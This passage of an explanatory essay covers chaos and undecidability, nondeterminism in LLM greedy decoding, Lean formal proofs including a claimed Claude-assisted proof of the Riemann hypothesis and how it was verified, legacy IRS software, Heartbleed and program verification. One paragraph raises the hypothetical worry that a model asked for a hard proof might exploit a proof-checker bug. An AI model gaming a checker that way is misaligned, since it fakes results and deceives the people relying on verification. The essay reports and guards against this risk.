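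Tucker proved that the attractor exists, that it survives small changes to Lorenz's coefficients, and that almost all starting points that lead to it have the same long-run averages. These properties are proved even though nobody can predict the system's individual paths for long. The proof also helps explain the system's behaviour, because it shows that the equations behave like a simpler geometric model that mathematicians already understood. But the proof is only as reliable as its C++ programs, in which Tucker found and fixed some bugs.

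Some systems don't even have predictable averages. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, began with maps that shift a row of digits by one place per step, as doubling θ does. He then added a rule that rewrites a few digits at the centre and shifts the row left or right depending on their original values. A Turing machine works this way, with the row as its tape. Moore showed that a single particle bouncing off a finite number of curved mirrors can carry out these steps, with a program encoded in its starting position.

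Predicting whether such a particle ever enters a certain region is a version of the halting problem, so it is undecidable even when the starting position is known exactly. In general, nobody can compute the particle's long-run averages or determine whether its motion is chaotic. Nearby paths typically separate more slowly than exponentially, so a system can have a Lyapunov exponent of zero and still be unpredictable. Moore described these examples as somewhat contrived, but according to Quanta Magazine (2025), physicists are now connecting undecidable problems with a growing number of physical systems.

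### Same weights, different texts

Rounding also explains why a language model can give different answers to the same question even when random sampling is off. Software normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding, yet the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next.

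The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the result, because the computer rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A language model computes many sums of thousands of terms. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run it often split such a sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the subtotals.

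According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary because a server processes several users' requests together, and how it splits the sums depends on how many requests there are. The paper rejects the common explanation that the parts finish in an unpredictable order. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, and the same holds for the other operations in a pass through a language model. The server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests at the same times, but a single user has no control over how busy it is.

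A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, because the most likely token stays the same. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two candidates have almost equal probability, a tiny numerical change can swap their order. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so the rest of the text can change too.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct. Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the versions must have diverged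 later.

The company then rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving models, adopted the same approach.

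### Chaos or only sensitivity?

Output can also vary with the type and number of GPUs, as well as with the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy and answer length varied between combinations in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but accuracy hardly varied in a 32-bit format. The variation was larger for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, as expected if every extra token is another chance of a near-tie.

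Several papers from 2026 call such behaviour chaos, but they measure different things. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied single passes through two models. They changed the input by tiny amounts. Most changes had no effect because rounding erased them, but a few caused sudden jumps. Around an input they had adjusted to produce a near-tie, the winning token differed between about 16% of neighbouring test points, even though no change was larger than about 10⁻⁸. With 64-bit numbers, the same pattern appeared at smaller scales.

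A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it has no long-run growth rate and, strictly speaking, no Lyapunov exponent. Islam and colleagues also found that the erratic behaviour largely averages out. A single measurement of the model's sensitivity in one direction gave more than 900, but the average over 100 slightly shifted inputs was close to 600, near the 615 calculated from the network's derivative. The jumps therefore seem to come from rounding, not from the function the weights define.

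Text generation is a better candidate for chaos because it is a repeated process. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) ran a small reasoning model with greedy decoding on pairs of inputs that differed by less than a thousandth in the numbers that represent the prompt. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens, and the difference between their activations could shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated. They report "hallmark signatures of chaos", but they observed jumps where a chaotic system would show smooth exponential growth, and could not estimate a robust Lyapunov exponent.

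In one of their tests, they limited how many earlier tokens the model could use. When this window was of intermediate size, identical new tokens filled it before the two runs separated. The model could then no longer use the altered prompt, so the small change in it never made the two texts diverge.

This is sensitivity, but not chaos in the strict sense. A computer has only finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself, so arguably no computer can be strictly chaotic. Still, when a computer runs x → 4x(1 − x), a rounding error can double about 53 times before it reaches the full range, and the exponential growth is easy to see. A difference between two texts can't start that small and grow in the same way, because the texts are either identical so far or differ by at least one whole token.

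Strict chaos can appear if the loop no longer picks a single token at each step. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) kept the prompt fixed and fed a model the average of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. (A token enters a model as a list of numbers, so tokens can be averaged.) Depending on the temperature and on a small change to the activations, the loop either settled into a repeating text, such as "is it is it", or wandered without repeating and had a positive Lyapunov exponent over the length of the run. Jones found chaotic loops in models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

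Jones then ran loops of the smallest model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The two runs separated for 190 of 192 chaotic loops, typically close to the step the horizon formula gives for their exponents. They stayed together for all 1,500 steps for 182 of 192 repeating loops. Jones also used interval arithmetic, as Tucker had, to prove that certain repeating loops exist and attract nearby states. The proofs cover all the model's layers, but only for particular loops at particular settings.

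These results matter more for the few methods that feed averages back in this way than for ordinary models. In a test on 256 school-level maths problems, regrouping the batches changed 21% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers under one such method, Soft Thinking, but only 2.3% under ordinary greedy decoding. Part of the gap may be because the model performed poorly with Soft Thinking, solving fewer than a third of the problems. Still, the 2.3% figure suggests that a text can change considerably while its final answer stays the same.

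There is less evidence about agents, which take many steps and often pass text to one another. Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding causes a significant share of the failures in multi-agent systems, but their experiments didn't include agents.

For ordinary text, no Lyapunov exponent can be used to predict when two runs that differ only in rounding will diverge. They first diverge at a token where the model's top two candidates are nearly tied, and the location of these near-ties depends on the text. A person with complete access can measure the gap between the top two candidates at every token and see where rounding might change the choice, but only by running the model.

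### What lies outside the weights

Two people with identical weights can therefore get different texts from the same prompt. To reproduce a run exactly, they also need the same number format, the same type and number of chips, and the same order of additions, which depends on the software and the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many evaluations treat greedy decoding as fully reproducible, and it explores further training as a way to widen the gap between the top candidates.

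When the software samples tokens at random, the output also depends on the temperature and the random seed. A computer usually generates "random" numbers by a fixed rule that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed produces the same draws. Even with the same seed, rounding can change the text. Suppose the software picks "yes" when the draw is below the model's probability for "yes". If the draw is 0.61803 and the probability comes out as 0.61804 in one batch and 0.61802 in another, the software picks "yes" in the first batch and a different token in the second.

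All these details are much easier to record than the state of the atmosphere. A developer who logs them, or who uses software that fixes the order of additions, can repeat a run to the last bit on the same kind of machine. An outside evaluator who receives only the weights can't count on reproducing the exact text a user saw. Rounding also affects certification, since a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for a program that rounds.

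## Computer-generated proofs, from the four-colour theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

Accepting Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor means trusting the C++ programs behind it. A formal proof requires much less trust. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, in practice by a computer. Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, traces their history back to Automath in 1967. Lean is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

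### How a program checks a proof

Suppose all we know about addition is two rules, in which S(n) means the number after n:

$$\text{(A)}\;\; a + 0 = a \qquad\qquad \text{(B)}\;\; a + S(b) = S(a + b)$$

A formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then looks like this:

```
1.  2 + 0 = 2           rule A
2.  2 + 1 = S(2 + 0)    rule B
3.  2 + 1 = 3           put line 1 into line 2
4.  2 + 2 = S(2 + 1)    rule B
5.  2 + 2 = 4           put line 3 into line 4
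```

A short program can check every line of a formal proof by comparing symbols. The method is the same for a million lines, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

With one more rule, induction, a proof of a few lines can cover infinitely many cases. Induction lets us conclude that a statement holds for every n if it holds for 0, and holds for S(n) whenever it holds for n. For example, 0 + n = n holds for 0 by rule A. If it holds for n, then 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n) by rule B, so it also holds for S(n), and therefore for every number.

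In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. People and AI models write their proofs in a more convenient language, with commands that search for missing steps. Lean expands the result into elementary steps, and the kernel checks those. If a search command has a bug, or an author cheats, the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results. So a reader has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on, the axioms, and the definitions used in the theorem's statement, but not the author or most of the software.

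In 1998 Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. After years of work, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. A formal proof later settled the matter, but it took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. Hales reports that in 2026 the AI company Anthropic generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

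### Proofs with too many cases to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. Such a map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, put the country back and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken found nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements of countries that such a map can't contain either, and proved that it would have to contain at least one of them. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check the arrangements, and no reader could repeat that by hand.

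In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, the proof assistant later used to check the fifth busy beaver number. They formalized a newer version of the argument with 633 arrangements, including the computer's part and the part people had done on paper. Accepting the theorem therefore no longer requires trusting the programs used in 1976.

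The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is easier to state, but its proof is far longer. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether we can colour each whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on.

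A list of 7,824 colours proves that it is possible, and a short program can check that list almost at once. To prove that it is impossible for 7,825, one has to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The mathematicians wrote the problem as a list of logical conditions, two for each triple. With x₃ meaning "3 is red", the triple 3, 4, 5 gives

$$(x_3 \text{ or } x_4 \text{ or } x_5) \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{not } x_3 \text{ or not } x_4 \text{ or not } x_5).$$

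If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue too, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. A program split the problem into a million cases and followed such forced choices until every case ended in a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processors, and the record of the steps filled about 200 terabytes. Other researchers later checked the result with a program they had proved correct.

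A child could check each step, but nobody has explained why the limit is 7,825, beyond showing that every case fails.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function begins as an infinite sum,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as it possibly could. Computers had found more than ten trillion zeros, all on that line, but this left the question as open as a billion balanced cells left the one about Rule 30.

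On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He released it as Lean code, without a paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

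According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools, many of them established theory that nobody had yet put into Lean. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the code, shows that the claim itself fits into two short files, and that the other 175,185 files support them.

### The four checks

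Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained what to ask about any AI-written Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions for Alpöge's code. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

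No program can check whether a formal statement matches the informal one, because the informal statement exists only in mathematicians' language. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper.

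For the Riemann hypothesis the check was easy. Experts had written the statement into Mathlib and vetted it before Alpöge's proof existed. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\;\; s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for } n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots,\;\; s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at s = 1, where it is otherwise undefined. Other famous problems are much harder to state formally. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

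Compiling a proof turns its source code into the elementary steps that a kernel can check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a bigger one. Jay says the Riemann hypothesis proof takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. Dozens of people reported compiling it successfully, and all got the same file of raw proof steps, about 62 gigabytes in size.

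A line somewhere in the proof's 175,187 files could have changed the meaning of a term or added an axiom, so the code might not prove the intended statement. Lean lets users declare any statement as an axiom, including the Riemann hypothesis itself. The community therefore wrote a separate file that uses only Mathlib and contains the statement without a proof. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found that they were the same. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

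**Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** A kernel that wrongly accepts one bad step can be made to accept a proof of anything. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether a model asked for a hard proof might look for a bug instead. Breitner had never seen a model try this without being told to, but still set out to build a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

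The result, con-leche, was ready in time and accepted the 1.47 million definitions and theorems in the exported proof in just over three minutes. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof, so a false proof would have had to pass every checker.

The guarantee for con-leche still depends on the assumption that the axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, don't contradict each other. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some such assumption is unavoidable. The checkers also run on chips that can fail, though dozens of machines are very unlikely to fail in the same way. Even so, there is much less doubt about the result than about almost any long proof that only people have checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities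 declared "full confidence" in it.

### Making the proof shorter and easier to follow

Alpöge first said the paper was missing because it was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days after the release, he called that figure a joke. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of the paper was probably unnecessary.

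That guess soon proved right. Volunteers first tried to delete code that the final theorems never use. According to Jay, this could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly all the code was in use, but much of it did simple things in a roundabout way. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. An ordinary computer can build the short one in an hour or two. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed the same kinds of checks, including verification by six kernels.

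The size of a certificate is a poor measure of how complicated the underlying mathematics is. The first proof was more than 200 times as long as one that Anthropic's team produced five days later, and even the shorter proof's 76,000 lines may not be the minimum. The same caution applies to other systems that seem too large to understand.

A shorter proof is still not an explanation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) offers a rough one, in three stages:

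1. Arguments from number theory give an upper bound on a certain sum over primes, valid throughout stretches of numbers that lie as far out as one likes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, that bound would have to fail somewhere in those stretches.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so if there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

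The last two stages use methods familiar to number theorists. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which builds long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of letting the number of links in a chain grow like the square root of the length of the sum. A reader can follow the outline without learning why the bound in the first stage holds.

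Rubinstein tried to fill that gap with a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for them.

### What is a proof worth if nobody can read it?

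In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, unlike a traditional proof, was not surveyable, meaning that a competent person could not check it from beginning to end. Mathematicians who accepted it were relying on a computer run, so in his view the theorem was the first to be known partly by experiment. He imagined a community on Mars with a brilliant mathematician called Simon, whose proofs always turn out to be right, so that the others eventually accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was much the same.

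The philosopher Paul Teller objected in 1980 that surveying is how people *recognise* a proof, and that an argument can be a proof whether or not anyone can survey it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker also objected, pointing out that long proofs on paper rest on calculations and on trust in the people who did them too.

Proof assistants have made Tymoczko's comparison weaker than it was in 1979. The Martians trust Simon's record, but accepting the Riemann proof doesn't require trusting Claude's, because programs checked every step Claude supplied, without the risk of fatigue or persuasion. Confidence in the proof still depends on physical machines working properly, so that part of Tymoczko's point remains, but human checking depends on people, who are less reliable. A proof that people can survey can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro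 Masullo's claimed proof of the same hypothesis, a surveyable 940-page draft written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

William Thurston, a leading geometer, had a different complaint, which checking a proof by computer cannot resolve. In a 1994 essay, he argued that mathematics aims to advance human understanding. He thought people were uneasy about the four-colour theorem because they wanted to know why it was true, and that doubts about whether it was true had little to do with their unease.

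Most reactions in 2026 were in Thurston's spirit. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, since a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, but also expected that distilling its ideas would take years. The mathematician Terence Tao had argued in a lecture that summer for giving less credit to whoever proves something first and more to those who digest proofs by explaining and improving them. Tao (2026) later announced three new results together in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and listed them by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last.

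Hales cares most about the reliability that mathematics offers to science. By that standard, a proof can be very valuable even if nobody has read it. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalisation of it. One is a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976, which was certain to be correct only if the hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. It is now certain to be correct, and programmers can use it without knowing what theta lifts are. Results that assume the hypothesis for broader families of functions are still conditional, because Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover those families. People who use the theorem in this way need to know exactly what it states, but they don't need to understand the ideas behind it. Someone who wants to extend the method to the broader families probably will, unless an AI model does that too.

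Computer-generated proofs don't have to be long. As *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) reports in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", Anthropic posted a five-page paper on 2 December 2026, signed by Claude, that settles this decades-old question. A matrix of complex numbers always has an eigenvector, so it maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, a matrix with infinitely many rows and columns) likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to the same report, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Computers have also checked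 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it didn't come in a form that people could study straight away, as this five-page proof did.

### A proof and a program

People could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. They needed to understand only the claim, because it is one line long, every term in it has an exact definition, and a fixed rule justifies each step of the proof.

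The raw Riemann proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, roughly as much as a language model with 31 billion weights stored in a 16-bit format, and no one can read either. Changing a step in a formal proof usually makes the kernel reject the proof. But a network's weights are not claims and don't follow from one another, so if we changed a weight from 0.37 to 0.38, the network would still run, and no checker could identify the new number as a mistake.

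A proof in Lean is a kind of program. Every expression in Lean has a type, which describes what sort of thing it is, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. Lean's kernel checks that the proof has that type. An image classifier also has a type, since it takes a grid of numbers and returns a list of numbers, but it would have the same type if all its weights were random.

To certify anything more, someone has to write down a property and prove that the weights satisfy it. For the six weights of the distance network, the proof took one line of algebra. Engineers have also proved properties of some software and some small networks. Stating the Hodge conjecture took 10,000 lines of definitions, but mathematicians knew what they were defining. For a classifier of cats and dogs, nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer is, because nobody has an exact definition of which grids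 of pixels show a cat.

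## Legacy code and obfuscated programs

An organisation can stop understanding its own software while the code keeps running, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has found. This can happen even though people write ordinary software line by line, for purposes they could explain at the time, so the owner of source code ought to understand it far better than the owner of a network understands its weights.

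The IRS's Individual Master File is the official record of individual taxpayers' accounts. Two core programs post returns and payments to each account, settle it, and determine whether the taxpayer gets a refund or a notice. Almost all of the agency's other software depends directly or indirectly on the results, according to *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The system had about 961,000 lines of code, and some of its programs had been running since 1963, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The code is in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and in assembly language, which is one step above the 0s and 1s that a processor executes.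 A typical line of assembly copies a number from one place in memory to another, and may work on only one type of computer.

In October 2021 GAO reported that the Master File had met all its performance targets for fiscal years 2019 and 2020, including a target of zero errors that crash the program. The IRS can reproduce the system's behaviour at any time by running it, but replacing the system has been much harder.

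Work on a replacement began in 2009. By September 2020 the IRS had spent $1.47 billion on development, nearly four times its estimate, and a key stage had slipped from 2014 to 2023. By September 2024 the agency was aiming to finish in fiscal year 2028, but in March 2025 it paused all its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. It still put a new engine for the core processing into production that year, though more work remained (Government Executive, 2026). In January 2026 The Spokesman-Review reported that the IRS was dropping a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe and would connect its existing data systems instead.

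Budget cuts, staff shortages and an overambitious plan account for part of this. But in 2014 the IRS began building a tool to translate the assembly code into Java, a modern language, and the tool's problems had little to do with money. It checked byte by byte that the Java produced the same output as the original. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, concluded in 2015 that the Java would keep the old program's tangled structure and that it did not adequately capture the business rules in the old code. The agency's developers found the Java more complex than the assembly, and anyone who maintained it would still have had to learn how the old mainframe worked. In 2017 the IRS decided not to run the translated code. Instead, its developers started from account events, such as a payment or an adjustment, worked out what the system had to do for each, and used the translation only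 as a reference.

So even a translation that reproduced the Master File's behaviour exactly would not have helped the IRS understand it. That understanding is scarce. TIGTA noted that assembly programmers can take years to learn the logic of the core programs, and that the number of these programmers is shrinking. In a privacy assessment, the IRS (2024) answered "No" when asked whether the new engine had a data dictionary, a document that explains what each stored item means. The agency's IT department lost 31% of its staff during 2025, according to MeriTalk.

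### Naur's theory of programming

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur offered an explanation for such cases in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory in their own heads of how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, and that the code and documentation are by-products. Someone who has the theory can say which feature of the world each part of the program handles, why that part is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes.

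Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. A second team wanted to extend it. They had the full code, extensive notes on the design, and advice from the original team. Yet in several major cases they proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The original team saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing design, using features that the documentation discussed at length. Ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original team's advice, the structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made that structure useless.

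Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought that nobody could rebuild the theory from the program's text alone, and that starting from scratch might be better.

The last claim seems too strong. Programmers often take over code from people they have never met and improve it. But some of what they need may not be in the code. Suppose a line in the Master File adds 30 days to a deadline for accounts with a certain code. Anyone who reads assembly can see what the line does, but they can't tell from it alone whether it implements a law still in force or works around a tape drive the agency scrapped in 1981.

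The same distinction applies to AI that reads old code. In March 2025 an IRS technology executive said that the agency could now use generative AI to extract the logic from its old code, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025). In December two members of Congress, Moore and DelBene (2025), asked the agency what the risks were. An employee told Government Executive in 2026 that staff didn't have the right tools yet. AI has improved very quickly, and a model may well read assembly better than most of the remaining programmers. It can describe what the code does, but working out what the code is for also requires old tax laws, memos and people's memories.

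### Heartbleed

Readable code can also contain a serious fault that its owners don't know about, because nobody has looked closely enough. In 2014 a large share of the world's web servers used OpenSSL, a free encryption library whose source code anyone could read. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that a connection is still working by sending the server a short text and a number giving the text's length. The server then sends the text back.

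OpenSSL trusted the number. If a request contained "bird" and gave the length as 4, the server returned "bird". If it contained "bird" and gave the length as 64,000, the server returned "bird" followed by the next 63,996 bytes of its own memory, which could include passwords and secret encryption keys. The repair was to ignore any request for which

$$1 + 2 + \text{claimed length} + 16 > \text{actual length of the message}.$$

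The 1 is for the byte that gives the message type, the 2 for the bytes that hold the claimed length, and the 16 for the padding every request must have.

A developer added the flaw later known as Heartbleed to OpenSSL on the last day of 2011, after a colleague had reviewed the code. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012, and it was in use for two years before the flaw became public in April 2014. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw while auditing the source code, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently while improving a tool that tests software from outside.

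Normal use would never have revealed Heartbleed, because correctly working software gives the right length. Like the extra neuron in the distance network, which has no effect until the first input exceeds 1,000, the bug stayed hidden on ordinary inputs. But it wasn't especially hard to find. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck rebuilt OpenSSL with a built-in check for illegal memory access, and a free tool that feeds a program altered inputs then found the bug in about six hours. Rebuilding OpenSSL this way requires the source code, which had been public all along. OpenSSL had only one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations, so few people were being paid to look.

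In 2026 AI made it much easier to search software for flaws. By mid-November the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025 ("Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025", Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but with twice as many recorded, the number exploited has also roughly doubled.

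Repairs have not always kept up with discoveries, although Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year ("Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws", Krebs on Security, October 2026). In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about ("Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). One likely reason for the lag is that maintainers have to change the code without breaking anything else, which takes the kind of knowledge Naur described.

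However many flaws a search finds, it can't show that none are left. That takes a proof.

### Proving a loop correct

This loop divides a whole number x by a whole number y, using only subtraction:

```
q = 0
r = x
while r >= y:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, it runs three times:

| | q | r | 5q + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
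| After pass 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The last column never changes. A statement that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every pass is a loop invariant. Here, for any x that isn't negative, the invariant is

$$x = qy + r \quad\text{and}\quad r \ge 0.$$

It holds at the start, because q is 0 and r is x. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards, because

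$$(q+1)y + (r-y) = qy + r = x,$$

and r can't become negative, since the loop subtracts y only when r is at least as large as y. When the loop stops, r is less than y. So q is the quotient and r is the remainder, for every x and y for which the loop stops.

Proving that the loop stops takes a separate argument. If y is at least 1, r shrinks by at least 1 on every pass and can't fall below 0, so the loop must stop. If y is 0, the loop runs for ever, even though the invariant stays true. Certifying the program therefore requires the condition that y is positive, which is easy to overlook when testing it on sensible examples.

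Tony Hoare published rules for proofs of this kind in 1969, using the same division program as an example. The hard part is usually finding the right invariant, after which a proof assistant can check the rest. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because each concerns a single program.

Someone trying to prove OpenSSL's heartbeat code safe would have got stuck at the flaw. The code in effect copied the text back in a loop, one byte at a time. Proving that the loop never reads past the end of the message requires knowing that the claimed length fits inside the message, and nothing in the code guaranteed that.

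### From one kernel to 123 libraries

The best-known proof about a large piece of software concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls everything else. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, which is small for a kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote an exact specification of how the kernel should respond to each request, then used a proof assistant to prove that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The kernel therefore never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop, or reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use.

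The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly half of which went into reusable tools. People using the kernel and adapting it to another type of chip had found 16 defects before verification of the C code started in earnest, and the verification revealed another 144.

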